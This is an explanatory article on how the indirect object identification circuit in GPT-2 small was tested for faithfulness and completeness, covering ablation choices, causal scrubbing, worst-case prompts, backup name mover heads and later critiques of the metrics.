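# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality: how the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small was tested

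## The task, the circuit and how parts of a model are switched off

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In 2022 a team from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and UC Berkeley used this approach to study how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, and called these heads and the connections between them a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes it as the most studied language model circuit. It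 is familiar enough that the language model Claude Opus 4.1 could list its heads and their functions from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found.

A plausible explanation of how a network works can be wrong. An attention head that picks out names in the sentences a researcher inspected may do something else in other sentences, and a head that does handle names may make no difference to the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests for their circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task alone about as well as the whole model does, complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. Each test involves switching off parts of the model and measuring how well the rest performs the task, so the results depend a good deal on how those parts are switched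 off.

### The task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of ending such a sentence with the name that is not the subject of its last clause. In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and the right answer, and John is the subject (S). John appears twice, in the opening clause (S1) and in the last clause (S2).

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. GPT-2 reads each of these words as a single token, the unit in which a language model takes in text, so each slot in a template always falls at the same position. Each template comes in two name orders, labelled with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. The example above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary), and "When John and Mary went to the store,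 John gave a drink to" has the order BABA. Wang and colleagues pooled the two orders in their 2022 analysis. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which broke the model's activations into features finer than whole heads, reports subtle differences between the mechanisms the model uses for the two orders.

The experiments also need sentences in which the task has no answer. The team made these by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Because no name occurs twice in these ABC prompts, nothing indicates whether Gary or Nora receives the flowers.

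The team scored the model using its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of IO minus the logit of S, so it is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the difference was positive in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that replicates part of the analysis with an interpretability software library.

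The logit difference leaves out every word the model could have predicted except the two names. On one prompt in the tutorial, the model gives Mary a probability of 70%, "the" 4.7% and John 4.5%. Across the full set of prompts, the average probability of IO is only 49%. The logit difference therefore separates the choice between the two names from the earlier step of predicting a name at all, and the circuit explains only that choice.

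### What is inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Every component in a layer reads the current vector at a position and adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits for the next token.

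Each layer has 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a "query" and compares it with the "keys" at that position and all earlier ones to compute attention weights. It then takes the sum of the "values" at those positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the residual stream. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

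We can draw the model, M, as a graph. The nodes are its components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. A circuit, C, is the part of the graph that a researcher thinks is responsible for some behaviour. In the IOI circuit, a node is more precisely a head at one token position, which is why Wang and colleagues could describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of the (head, position) pairs.

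### The circuit

The claim is that seven classes of heads in GPT-2 small together carry out a three-step procedure: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | copy information about S1 one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | attend to S1 and write its position |
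| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | supply the same signal by way of the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | turn the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
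| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | take over when the name movers are off |

In the example sentence, the circuit starts at the second "John", where the duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John". The induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous token head has already copied information about the first "John" to the following word, "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" match that information. Induction heads normally continue repeated text by finding what followed a word last time and predicting it again. TransformerLens calls their presence here surprising, since the word "went" isn't useful here and the model already has simpler heads for spotting duplicates. It suggests that training may have produced these heads for other purposes and the model reused them.

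The S-inhibition heads then move this information from the second "John" to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, so that those heads attend less to John and more to Mary. Wang and colleagues found that this output encodes both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and that position matters more. They separated the two by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered prompts. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the subject unchanged but the two names swapped in the opening clause, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model preferred John.

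The name mover heads come last. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on IO and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the team fed names directly through the part of each head that determines its output. The input name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong, but they did not test the idea. The team found the backup heads only after knocking out the name movers and seeing that the model could still do the task.

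The team found most of the circuit with path patching, working backwards from the logits. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and chose one route from a head to the output or to another head's input. Along that route only, they replaced the head's activation with its activation from the matching ABC prompt. If the logit difference fell sharply, they took the route to be part of the mechanism.

It is less clear which heads belong to the circuit than the table suggests. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and *Interpretability in the Wild* calls them "fuzzy" members of their classes and discusses them in an appendix. An earlier version of the abstract counted 28 heads, and according to TransformerLens, a later version of the paper added head 9.0 and dropped head 11.3.

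Haklay and colleagues found some independent support for the classes. They reasoned that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped weights between pairs of heads, used the size of the change as a distance, and scored groupings from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For 18 of the circuit's heads, in six classes, the published grouping scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The published grouping is far better than chance, but at 0.21 the heads are still only loosely clustered, and the distance covers only how they behave on IOI prompts.

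### Running the circuit alone

To measure what the circuit does by itself, researchers switch off the rest of the model through knockout, or ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something that carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues tried setting outputs to zero, found the results noisy and rejected the method. Later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, and removing that offset can make them malfunction for reasons unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that a circuit needs more components to maintain its performance under zero ablation.

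Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, replacing each silenced head's output with its average output over ABC prompts. Averaging removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head is carrying, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is carrying a name. They averaged over each template separately because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so pooling the templates would have removed grammatical information as well as the names. According to Miller and colleagues, each average used only about seven ABC prompts. By comparison, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples for its mean ablations.

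When the circuit runs alone, every head outside it outputs its ABC average at every position. The 26 heads inside it keep their real output only at the positions where they belong to the circuit. For example, head 9.9 runs normally at the final "to" and outputs its average everywhere else.

The main alternative is resample ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt, here a single ABC prompt, instead of the average over many. The replacement is an activation the model actually produces, which an average may not be, but it also reflects the particular names in that prompt. Researchers have not settled on a single method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) ran its main experiments with zero ablation, while acknowledging that zero is arbitrary, and then repeated them with mean ablation.

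The ablation method also determines what the circuit has to explain. Under mean ablation, the ablated heads still pass on the information that the sentence calls for a name, so the circuit does not need to include the components that work this out, although it would under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task cannot be separated from the ablation method.

The team learned from an early mistake how much the choice of reference prompts matters. They first took the averages over IOI prompts, and knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads then had little effect. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the averaged output still carried the information that some name occurred twice, though not which one. The heads therefore kept supplying part of their signal while nominally switched off. Averaging over ABC prompts, in which no name recurs, removes that information too.

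The circuit as tested also differs from the circuit as drawn. The paper's diagram specifies edges, which show which heads feed which others, but the knockouts act on nodes. A head that stays on passes its output to every later component, including those the diagram doesn't connect it to. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit specified by its edges should be tested by cutting edges. The evidence for the individual edges comes from path patching, and knocking out nodes adds little to it.

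### What always stays on

Every test of the circuit leaves the MLPs switched on in all 12 layers, along with the embeddings and the normalisation steps between components. The MLPs still process whatever the remaining heads output. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and IOI mostly requires moving the right name to the end of the sentence.

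When the team knocked out the first layer's MLP, the logit difference changed sign, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. TransformerLens suggests that the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, so removing it damages nearly everything GPT-2 small does. If so, its importance in this task is unsurprising. But when the team knocked out all the later MLPs together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, and the paper leaves their role to future work. "The circuit alone" means 26 heads plus every MLP in the model, so a good score for it is evidence about which heads matter but doesn't fully explain the computation.

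### The measure F

All three tests rest on one quantity. For a circuit C,

F(C) = the average, over IOI prompts X, of [logit of IO − logit of S] when C runs on X.

F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference, 3.56. By this measure, the circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of the model's performance. A backslash marks removal, so F(M \ K) is the model's average logit difference after the set of heads K is knocked out, and F(C \ K) is the circuit's after the same knockout.

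F is an average, so it can hide large differences between prompts. On the eight prompts in TransformerLens' tutorial, the whole model's logit difference ranges from 1.72, where Sid gives an apple to Dan, to 5.77, where Martin gives a drink to Amy. A circuit could match F(M) closely even if its logit difference were higher than the model's on some prompts and lower on others.

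## Faithfulness: does the circuit perform like the whole model?

Wang and colleagues measure how faithful a circuit is by the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|,

where a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46. F(C) is therefore 3.10, and dividing that by the model's 3.56 gives the figure of 87%.

Later work usually reports this percentage, the recovered share, instead of the gap. The two measures can rank circuits differently when one outscores the model. A circuit with an average of 4.02 would also have a gap of 0.46, but its recovered share would be 113%, which looks better than 87% even though the circuit is no closer to the model.

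Published figures for this result differ. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, quote the faithfulness score as 0.2. They presumably mean the gap, which would put the recovered share at about 94%. The version of the paper that describes 26 heads gives 0.46, so the 0.2 may belong to the 28-head circuit in the earlier abstract by Wang and colleagues. A table in the 26-head version's own appendix also conflicts with the 87%. It lists the circuit's average logit difference, before any of its heads are turned off, as 2.62, which is only 74% of the model's. The paper does not explain why this differs from 3.10. The two experiments may have used different prompts or different reference averages, and small changes of that kind matter a good deal.

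### How the score changes with the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different choices at each step and compared the recovered shares.

| Choice in the 2022 test | Alternative | Effect on the recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate heads outside the circuit | Ablate edges outside the circuit | Much higher |
| Put in an average over ABC prompts | Put in the output on one ABC prompt | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for edges) |
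| Follow the token positions in the circuit | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Pool the two name orders | Score them separately | Higher for BABA than for ABBA |
| Use about seven ABC prompts per average | Use more | Rises with the number of prompts |
| Average over prompts, then take the ratio | Take the ratio for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result for edges is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Cutting every edge missing from the diagram, position by position, is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues proposed. In that test the median recovered share is well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. The connections that the original test left in place, but that the diagram omits, must on balance weaken this effect in the whole model.

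The effect of the averaging set probably has a simpler cause. An average over seven prompts still carries traces of the names in those prompts, which can push the model towards particular wrong answers. With more prompts, these traces cancel out.

An example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the 2022 method gives a recovered share of 100%. Calculating the share for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the model barely prefers either name on a prompt, the denominator is tiny and the percentage can be enormous. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with recovered shares in the tens of thousands of percent.

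Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task, so none of these scores is the right one in every case. Their example uses Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program instead of learned in training. One of them computes, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". An attention head in this model needs each token's position, which it receives along an edge from the input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation substitutes activations from another input, where the positions are the same, so the information survives and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit using zero ablation but searched for it with methods based on resample ablation, which seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used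 the same type of ablation for both, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

They therefore advise researchers to ablate edges when a circuit is specified by its edges, and to ablate at specific token positions when it specifies those. For other choices, there is often no single correct option, so researchers should decide exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform and report the full procedure. By this standard, the 87% figure is a sound measure of the faithfulness of the 26 heads, but not of the circuit diagram.

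### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, partly in response to the IOI work. It starts from a hypothesis about which paths through the network matter. The researcher rewrites the network as a tree, so that each path from the input to the output has its own copy of the components along it. The paths in the hypothesis receive the real prompt, and the others receive a different one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should hardly change, because the other paths are irrelevant to it. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical.

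Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later applied a simple form of the method to the IOI circuit. For the paths outside the circuit, he used prompts with the same template but a randomly chosen subject and indirect object. In his first experiment, he let information pass freely through the MLPs on every path of the circuit and scrambled all attention heads outside it. The logit difference was 1.85, or 50% ± 57 of the original. In the second, he kept only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, plus some early paths so that the circuit's heads could still access the names. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% ± 64 of the original.

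The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across prompts, so they measure how much the result varies between prompts, not the uncertainty in the average. Variengien used 100 prompts, and if we treat these as independent, the uncertainty in each average is only about six percentage points. Both the drop from 87% and the large variation are real. Variengien did not know what caused the variation but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small.

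Variengien gave two reasons for the drop. Resample ablation does more damage than mean ablation here, since it feeds the model specific wrong names. Causal scrubbing also selects paths rather than whole heads. In the original test, for example, the name movers at the end of the sentence could receive the correct output of the induction heads at S2, a connection that the circuit doesn't include. He concluded that the explanation was weaker than he had thought from the 87% figure, though the scores were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

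That reading seems fair for the first experiment, but it is harder to reconcile with the second, in which nearly four-fifths of the effect disappears when the circuit has to work mainly through the connections among its own heads.

### What an average can hide

Faithfulness compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 6 on the first and 0 on the second, both averages are 3. The gap is then zero and the recovered share is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt and gives the two names equal logits on the second.

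Lawrence Chan, a developer of causal scrubbing who had helped the team respond to its conference reviewers, raised this problem in a later review of the paper. He thought the circuit was probably overfitted to its metric. The circuit no longer matches the model well if we average the absolute differences between them on each prompt. In the invented example, this average would be 3 instead of 0.

Chan nevertheless defended the original metric. Some of the variation in a model's behaviour is noise, and a researcher using a measure that penalises every deviation has to explain the noise too. In the extreme case, the researcher would have to explain a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting. Chan added that the choice of metric depends on the purpose. The average is appropriate for learning how a model usually succeeds, but explaining its average success isn't enough to learn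 when it fails.

Chan had a doubt about recovered shares that applies to most work on circuits. Suppose random guessing gives a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 10, the full model's loss is 2.1 and the circuit's is 2.6. The circuit has recovered 93.7% of the full model's improvement over guessing. But a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also have a loss of 2.6, so the circuit could leave out everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one.

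Measurements on individual prompts support the concern about averages. Even with the method held fixed, Miller and colleagues found that the recovered share varied widely between prompts and was close to 100% on few of them. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise its score may come from very high and very low values that cancel out.

Shi and colleagues counted how often the circuit had a higher logit difference than the model on the same input. If the two were equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and a circuit passed if it happened on 40% to 60% of inputs. The IOI circuit failed, with a higher logit difference on 24% of inputs, although it was more faithful than random circuits in a separate test. The count doesn't reflect how far apart the two values are, so a circuit that was always slightly below the model would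 also fail. The result also depends on the method. Shi and colleagues cut edges, used resample ablation and ignored token positions. In the test by Miller and colleagues that followed the circuit's token positions, the circuit had a higher logit difference than the model on more than half of the prompts.

### The worst cases

A researcher who wants to rely on a circuit for safety may care most about the inputs on which it fails. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), giving one million pairs. In each pair, the corrupted prompt supplied the replacement values for every edge outside the circuit. They then computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

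The mean divergence between the model and the circuit was 5.15, and the maximum was 14.64. The divergence would be 5.15 if the model were certain of a word and the circuit gave that word a probability of 0.6%. The pair with the largest divergence involved the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

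Romantic objects were common among the failures. Of the ten worst pairs, four had a kiss as the object and two had a necklace, and a breakdown of all the pairs by object showed the same tendency. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. This is a guess, and the other four pairs involved a basketball, which is not romantic. In all ten pairs, a man also gives something to a woman, while the corrupted prompt appears to contain only men's names. The names may therefore matter as much as the objects, but it is hard to tell with only eight objects in the dataset.

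The researchers mixed the clean and corrupted prompts freely, so a sentence about a kiss in a house could receive replacement values from a sentence about a drink in a garden. In the original data, each pair had the same place and object. When the researchers restored that matching, the mean fell to 0.59, about a ninth of its previous value, though the maximum was still 8.83. They argue that free mixing is justified because the proposed mechanism handles only names, so changing the place or object should not affect it.

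KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the circuit explains only the choice between two names. A circuit that wrongly predicts "them" may still rank Tiffany above Sean. The failures on matched prompts are more damaging. In one, an ordinary sentence from the task's templates, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model predicted "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence, so it failed at the IOI task itself.

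### Changed prompts

If the circuit describes how GPT-2 small works, it should also predict what happens when the sentences change. The proposed procedure discards any name that occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that they could confuse the model by repeating the right answer too. For example, they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something.

The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which it ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the team put the subject's name in the extra sentence instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

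The experiment supports the idea that the model relies on detecting repetition. It also shows that the three-step procedure is incomplete. When both names are repeated, the procedure has no name left to output, but the model still preferred the correct name on about three-quarters of the prompts.

That experiment tested the whole model. In 2024 Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone on such prompts, and it did better than the whole model, even though the circuit should have failed on them.

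The model's own logit difference shrinks on these prompts, which makes it easier to beat. But the circuit's success still needs explaining, and the explanation lies in the knockout:

1. In the whole model, the duplicate token and induction heads can respond at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The S-inhibition heads attend to both places, so the signal that normally steers the name movers away from John alone becomes muddled.
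3. When the circuit runs alone, the duplicate token and induction heads keep their real output only at the second "John", the one position where they belong to the circuit.
4. At the second "Mary", the knockout puts in their average output over prompts in which no name recurs. This erases the evidence that "Mary" is a repetition.
5. The S-inhibition heads now pass on a clear signal about John, and the name movers turn to Mary.

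The researchers specified where the heads may act, which built into the circuit the information about which repetition matters. The circuit is therefore unfaithful when it outperforms the model, because it succeeds for a reason that doesn't exist in the model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used an automatic method to find separate circuits in GPT-2 small for variants of the IOI task, such as sentences with different syntax or three people instead of two. They then tested each circuit on another variant. In six of the seven pairs of variants, only one circuit remained faithful on the other variant's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did.

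## Completeness: does the circuit still match the model when heads are removed?

To check that they had found every head that copies the right name into the output, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the altered model and found that other heads had taken over. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now increased it.

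The team kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of these heads attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do, two copy both names about equally, one favours the subject's name, and one attends mainly to the subject's second occurrence. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

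Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover in more detail, using zero ablation and prompts from a single template. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, although these heads had added 2.52 to it directly. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. These other heads therefore compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. Some of that compensation must come from the negative name movers, which are among the 133.

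A faithfulness test can easily miss backup name mover heads, because a circuit can do well without them as long as the name movers are on. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch such omissions.

### The definition

A circuit C is complete if, for every subset K of its heads, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. In other words, if we remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform about equally well.

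Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so either one is enough to do the task. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since F(C₁) and F(M) are both 3. Let K be all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so F(C₁ \ K) is 0, but the model still has C₂, so F(M \ K) is 3. The incompleteness score is 3, the maximum in this example. If the researcher adds C₂ to the circuit, the score for the same K drops to 0.

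The name movers and their backups only roughly resemble this OR. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the other two reductions. The two groups clearly compensate for each other. But about half of the original logit difference remained even after all eleven were removed, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

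If K is the empty set, no heads are removed and the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap, |F(C) − F(M)|. For the IOI circuit, this gap is 0.46.

### Searching for the worst knockout

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and scoring each one means running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Shi and colleagues point out that completeness and minimality both require a search of this kind, whereas faithfulness is a single measurement. Wang and colleagues could only sample the subsets, which they did in three ways:

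- **Random subsets:** they drew ten sets uniformly from all the possible ones.
- **Whole classes:** they removed all the heads of one class together, such as the name movers.
- **Greedy search:** they started with an empty K, drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random, added the highest-scoring one to K, and repeated the process. They ran this search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run.

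Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of F(M). This figure is unrelated to the 87% for faithfulness, where a high percentage is good. Here a high percentage is bad, because it means that the circuit and the model differ greatly after losing the same heads.

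One of the sets consists of two name movers (9.9 and 9.6), two induction heads (5.8 and 5.5) and a previous token head (2.2). Because the set mixes classes, it is hard to tell which function the model performs by other means. If the model had outperformed the circuit after losing only its name movers, we could infer that the circuit lacked some substitute for them. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work. All four sets they list contain at least one induction head and one previous token head, so the missing parts may be related to how the model detects the repeated name, but four sets are too few to settle this.

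Random sampling was likely to miss these sets because they are small. They contain four to seven heads, while a random subset of the circuit's 26 heads contains 13 on average. Only about 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer, so ten random draws had an 86% chance of including none that small.

There is also a discrepancy in the paper's account of the greedy search. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that they chose heads to maximise the incompleteness score. The pseudocode in their appendix instead picks the head v with the largest value of

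|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|,

which is the change in the circuit's own score. The whole model does not appear in this expression. If the team ran the search as printed, it favoured heads that matter to the circuit, and incompleteness played a part only when they chose which sets to keep. The 3.09 stands either way, because one bad subset is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete. But a search aimed directly at incompleteness might have found an even larger gap.

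The causal scrubbing results, in which the logit difference fell by half or more, also suggest that the circuit leaves out paths that matter.

### A smaller circuit for comparison

Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on a "naive" circuit to see how informative the tests were. This circuit has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It contains no backup or negative name movers.

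| Test | Full circuit (26 heads) | Naive circuit (13 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random subsets and whole classes | Small gaps | Model does much better than circuit |
| Greedy search | Gaps of up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

The naive circuit has half as many heads as the full circuit and is, if anything, more faithful. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

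Knocking out whole classes of heads does separate the full circuit from the naive one. When the name movers are removed, the model can fall back on its backups, but the naive circuit has none. This result is not fully independent evidence for the full circuit, because the team found the backups by knocking out the name movers and then added them. The circuit was in effect built to pass this test. The greedy search tried combinations that had not been used to build the circuit, and there the extra heads brought no clear improvement.

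The two circuits may still differ in how incomplete they are. The greedy search looks for the worst case, so one serious omission can produce a large gap however many others a researcher has repaired. Its result is good evidence that both circuits lack something, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

### Objections to the formula

Niels and Iván, who examined the three criteria during a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, argue that the completeness formula does not match the ordinary meaning of "completeness". Because the formula includes the faithfulness gap as a special case, any unfaithful circuit also counts as incomplete. A researcher therefore can't tell from a bad score which of the two problems the circuit has.

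They also object that the formula only removes heads from a circuit and never tests whether adding something would improve it, as one would expect a completeness test to do. The objection is right about the procedure but goes a little too far. In the OR example, removing C₁ does show that something is missing, although it doesn't identify the missing part.

In their strangest example, removing a node makes a circuit complete. Node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and so cancel out. The circuit {A, +1} gives the wrong answer because nothing cancels the +1, and it is incomplete by the formula. Adding the −1 node would fix this, but so would removing the +1 node, since {A} is complete by itself. A high incompleteness score can therefore mean that a circuit has too many nodes.

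Completeness also requires a circuit to include dormant backups. Niels and Iván describe a model in which node B₁ does part of the task and suppresses B₂, which could do the same job. A circuit without B₂ performs perfectly while B₁ is present, but if someone removes B₁, the model recovers and the circuit does not. They call the requirement to include B₂ a design decision that one can argue for or against.

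The argument against requiring a circuit to include backup heads such as B₂ is that they act only after an experimenter has removed other heads, so they add little to an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes an ordinary sentence. Including them also makes the explanation considerably longer, since they make up 8 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

Completeness matters most when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who deleted the name movers to remove this behaviour would find it nearly intact, because backup heads would take over. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that an audit based on the undamaged model can seem to have located or removed a behaviour while the model reroutes the computation. Backup heads also distort the experiments that researchers use to find circuits, because removing the name movers has so little effect that they look almost irrelevant.

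The case against including the backup heads is weaker for GPT-2 small than for the invented model, because they are partly active even before any heads are removed. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, and knocking out all eight lowers it about as much as knocking out the three name movers. They belong in an account of the intact model too, though in a smaller role.

### Removing the whole circuit

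Many researchers now use "completeness" for a simpler test: if we remove the circuit from the model, the behaviour should disappear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

completeness = [F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated and F stands for whatever measure of performance suits the task. A perfect circuit scores 0, because the model without it does no better than a model with everything switched off. They measure faithfulness on the same scale, where a perfect circuit scores 1.

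Arora and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for their completeness test, but the two definitions differ. If K is the entire circuit, the original formula becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, which matches the top line of the newer one apart from its sign. The newer test therefore checks only one of the 67 million subsets, so it takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. It still detects the omission in the OR example, because removing C₁ leaves C₂ running and the behaviour survives.

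However, a circuit can pass the newer test while leaving out most of the mechanism. If a task needs ten parts working together, removing any one of them destroys the behaviour, so a circuit consisting of that single part looks complete. In GPT-2 small, knocking out the first MLP alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, but that MLP is not a full account of how the model does the task. The newer test is therefore useful only alongside the faithfulness test, which such a circuit would fail.

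### Why searches miss half of an OR

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace incompleteness largely to OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough to activate a component. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising. Like path patching, they replace one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, and they keep the connection if the output changes.

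Suppose A₁ and A₂ both feed B, and either is enough to activate it. A search that tests one connection after another discards A₁, because noising it changes nothing while A₂ still works. With A₁ gone, noising A₂ changes the output, so the search keeps A₂. The circuit ends up with only the input that was tested last. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once can miss both.

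Denoising reverses the procedure by starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one normal activation at a time. Restoring either A₁ or A₂ activates B, so denoising finds both. Unlike the original procedure, it misses the inputs to AND gates, where B needs both inputs and restoring one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two procedures in three existing search methods.

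They tested the results on GPT-2 small with IOI and two other tasks, using the newer meaning of completeness. For circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found with both procedures damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. Using both procedures also gave more consistent circuits from run to run, which fits the idea that noising selects arbitrarily among interchangeable parts.

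Chen and colleagues compared the gates in one IOI circuit with the head classes from 2022. The OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, while the AND gates tended to join heads of different classes. This supports the original description of the circuit as a series of necessary steps, each of which several heads can perform.

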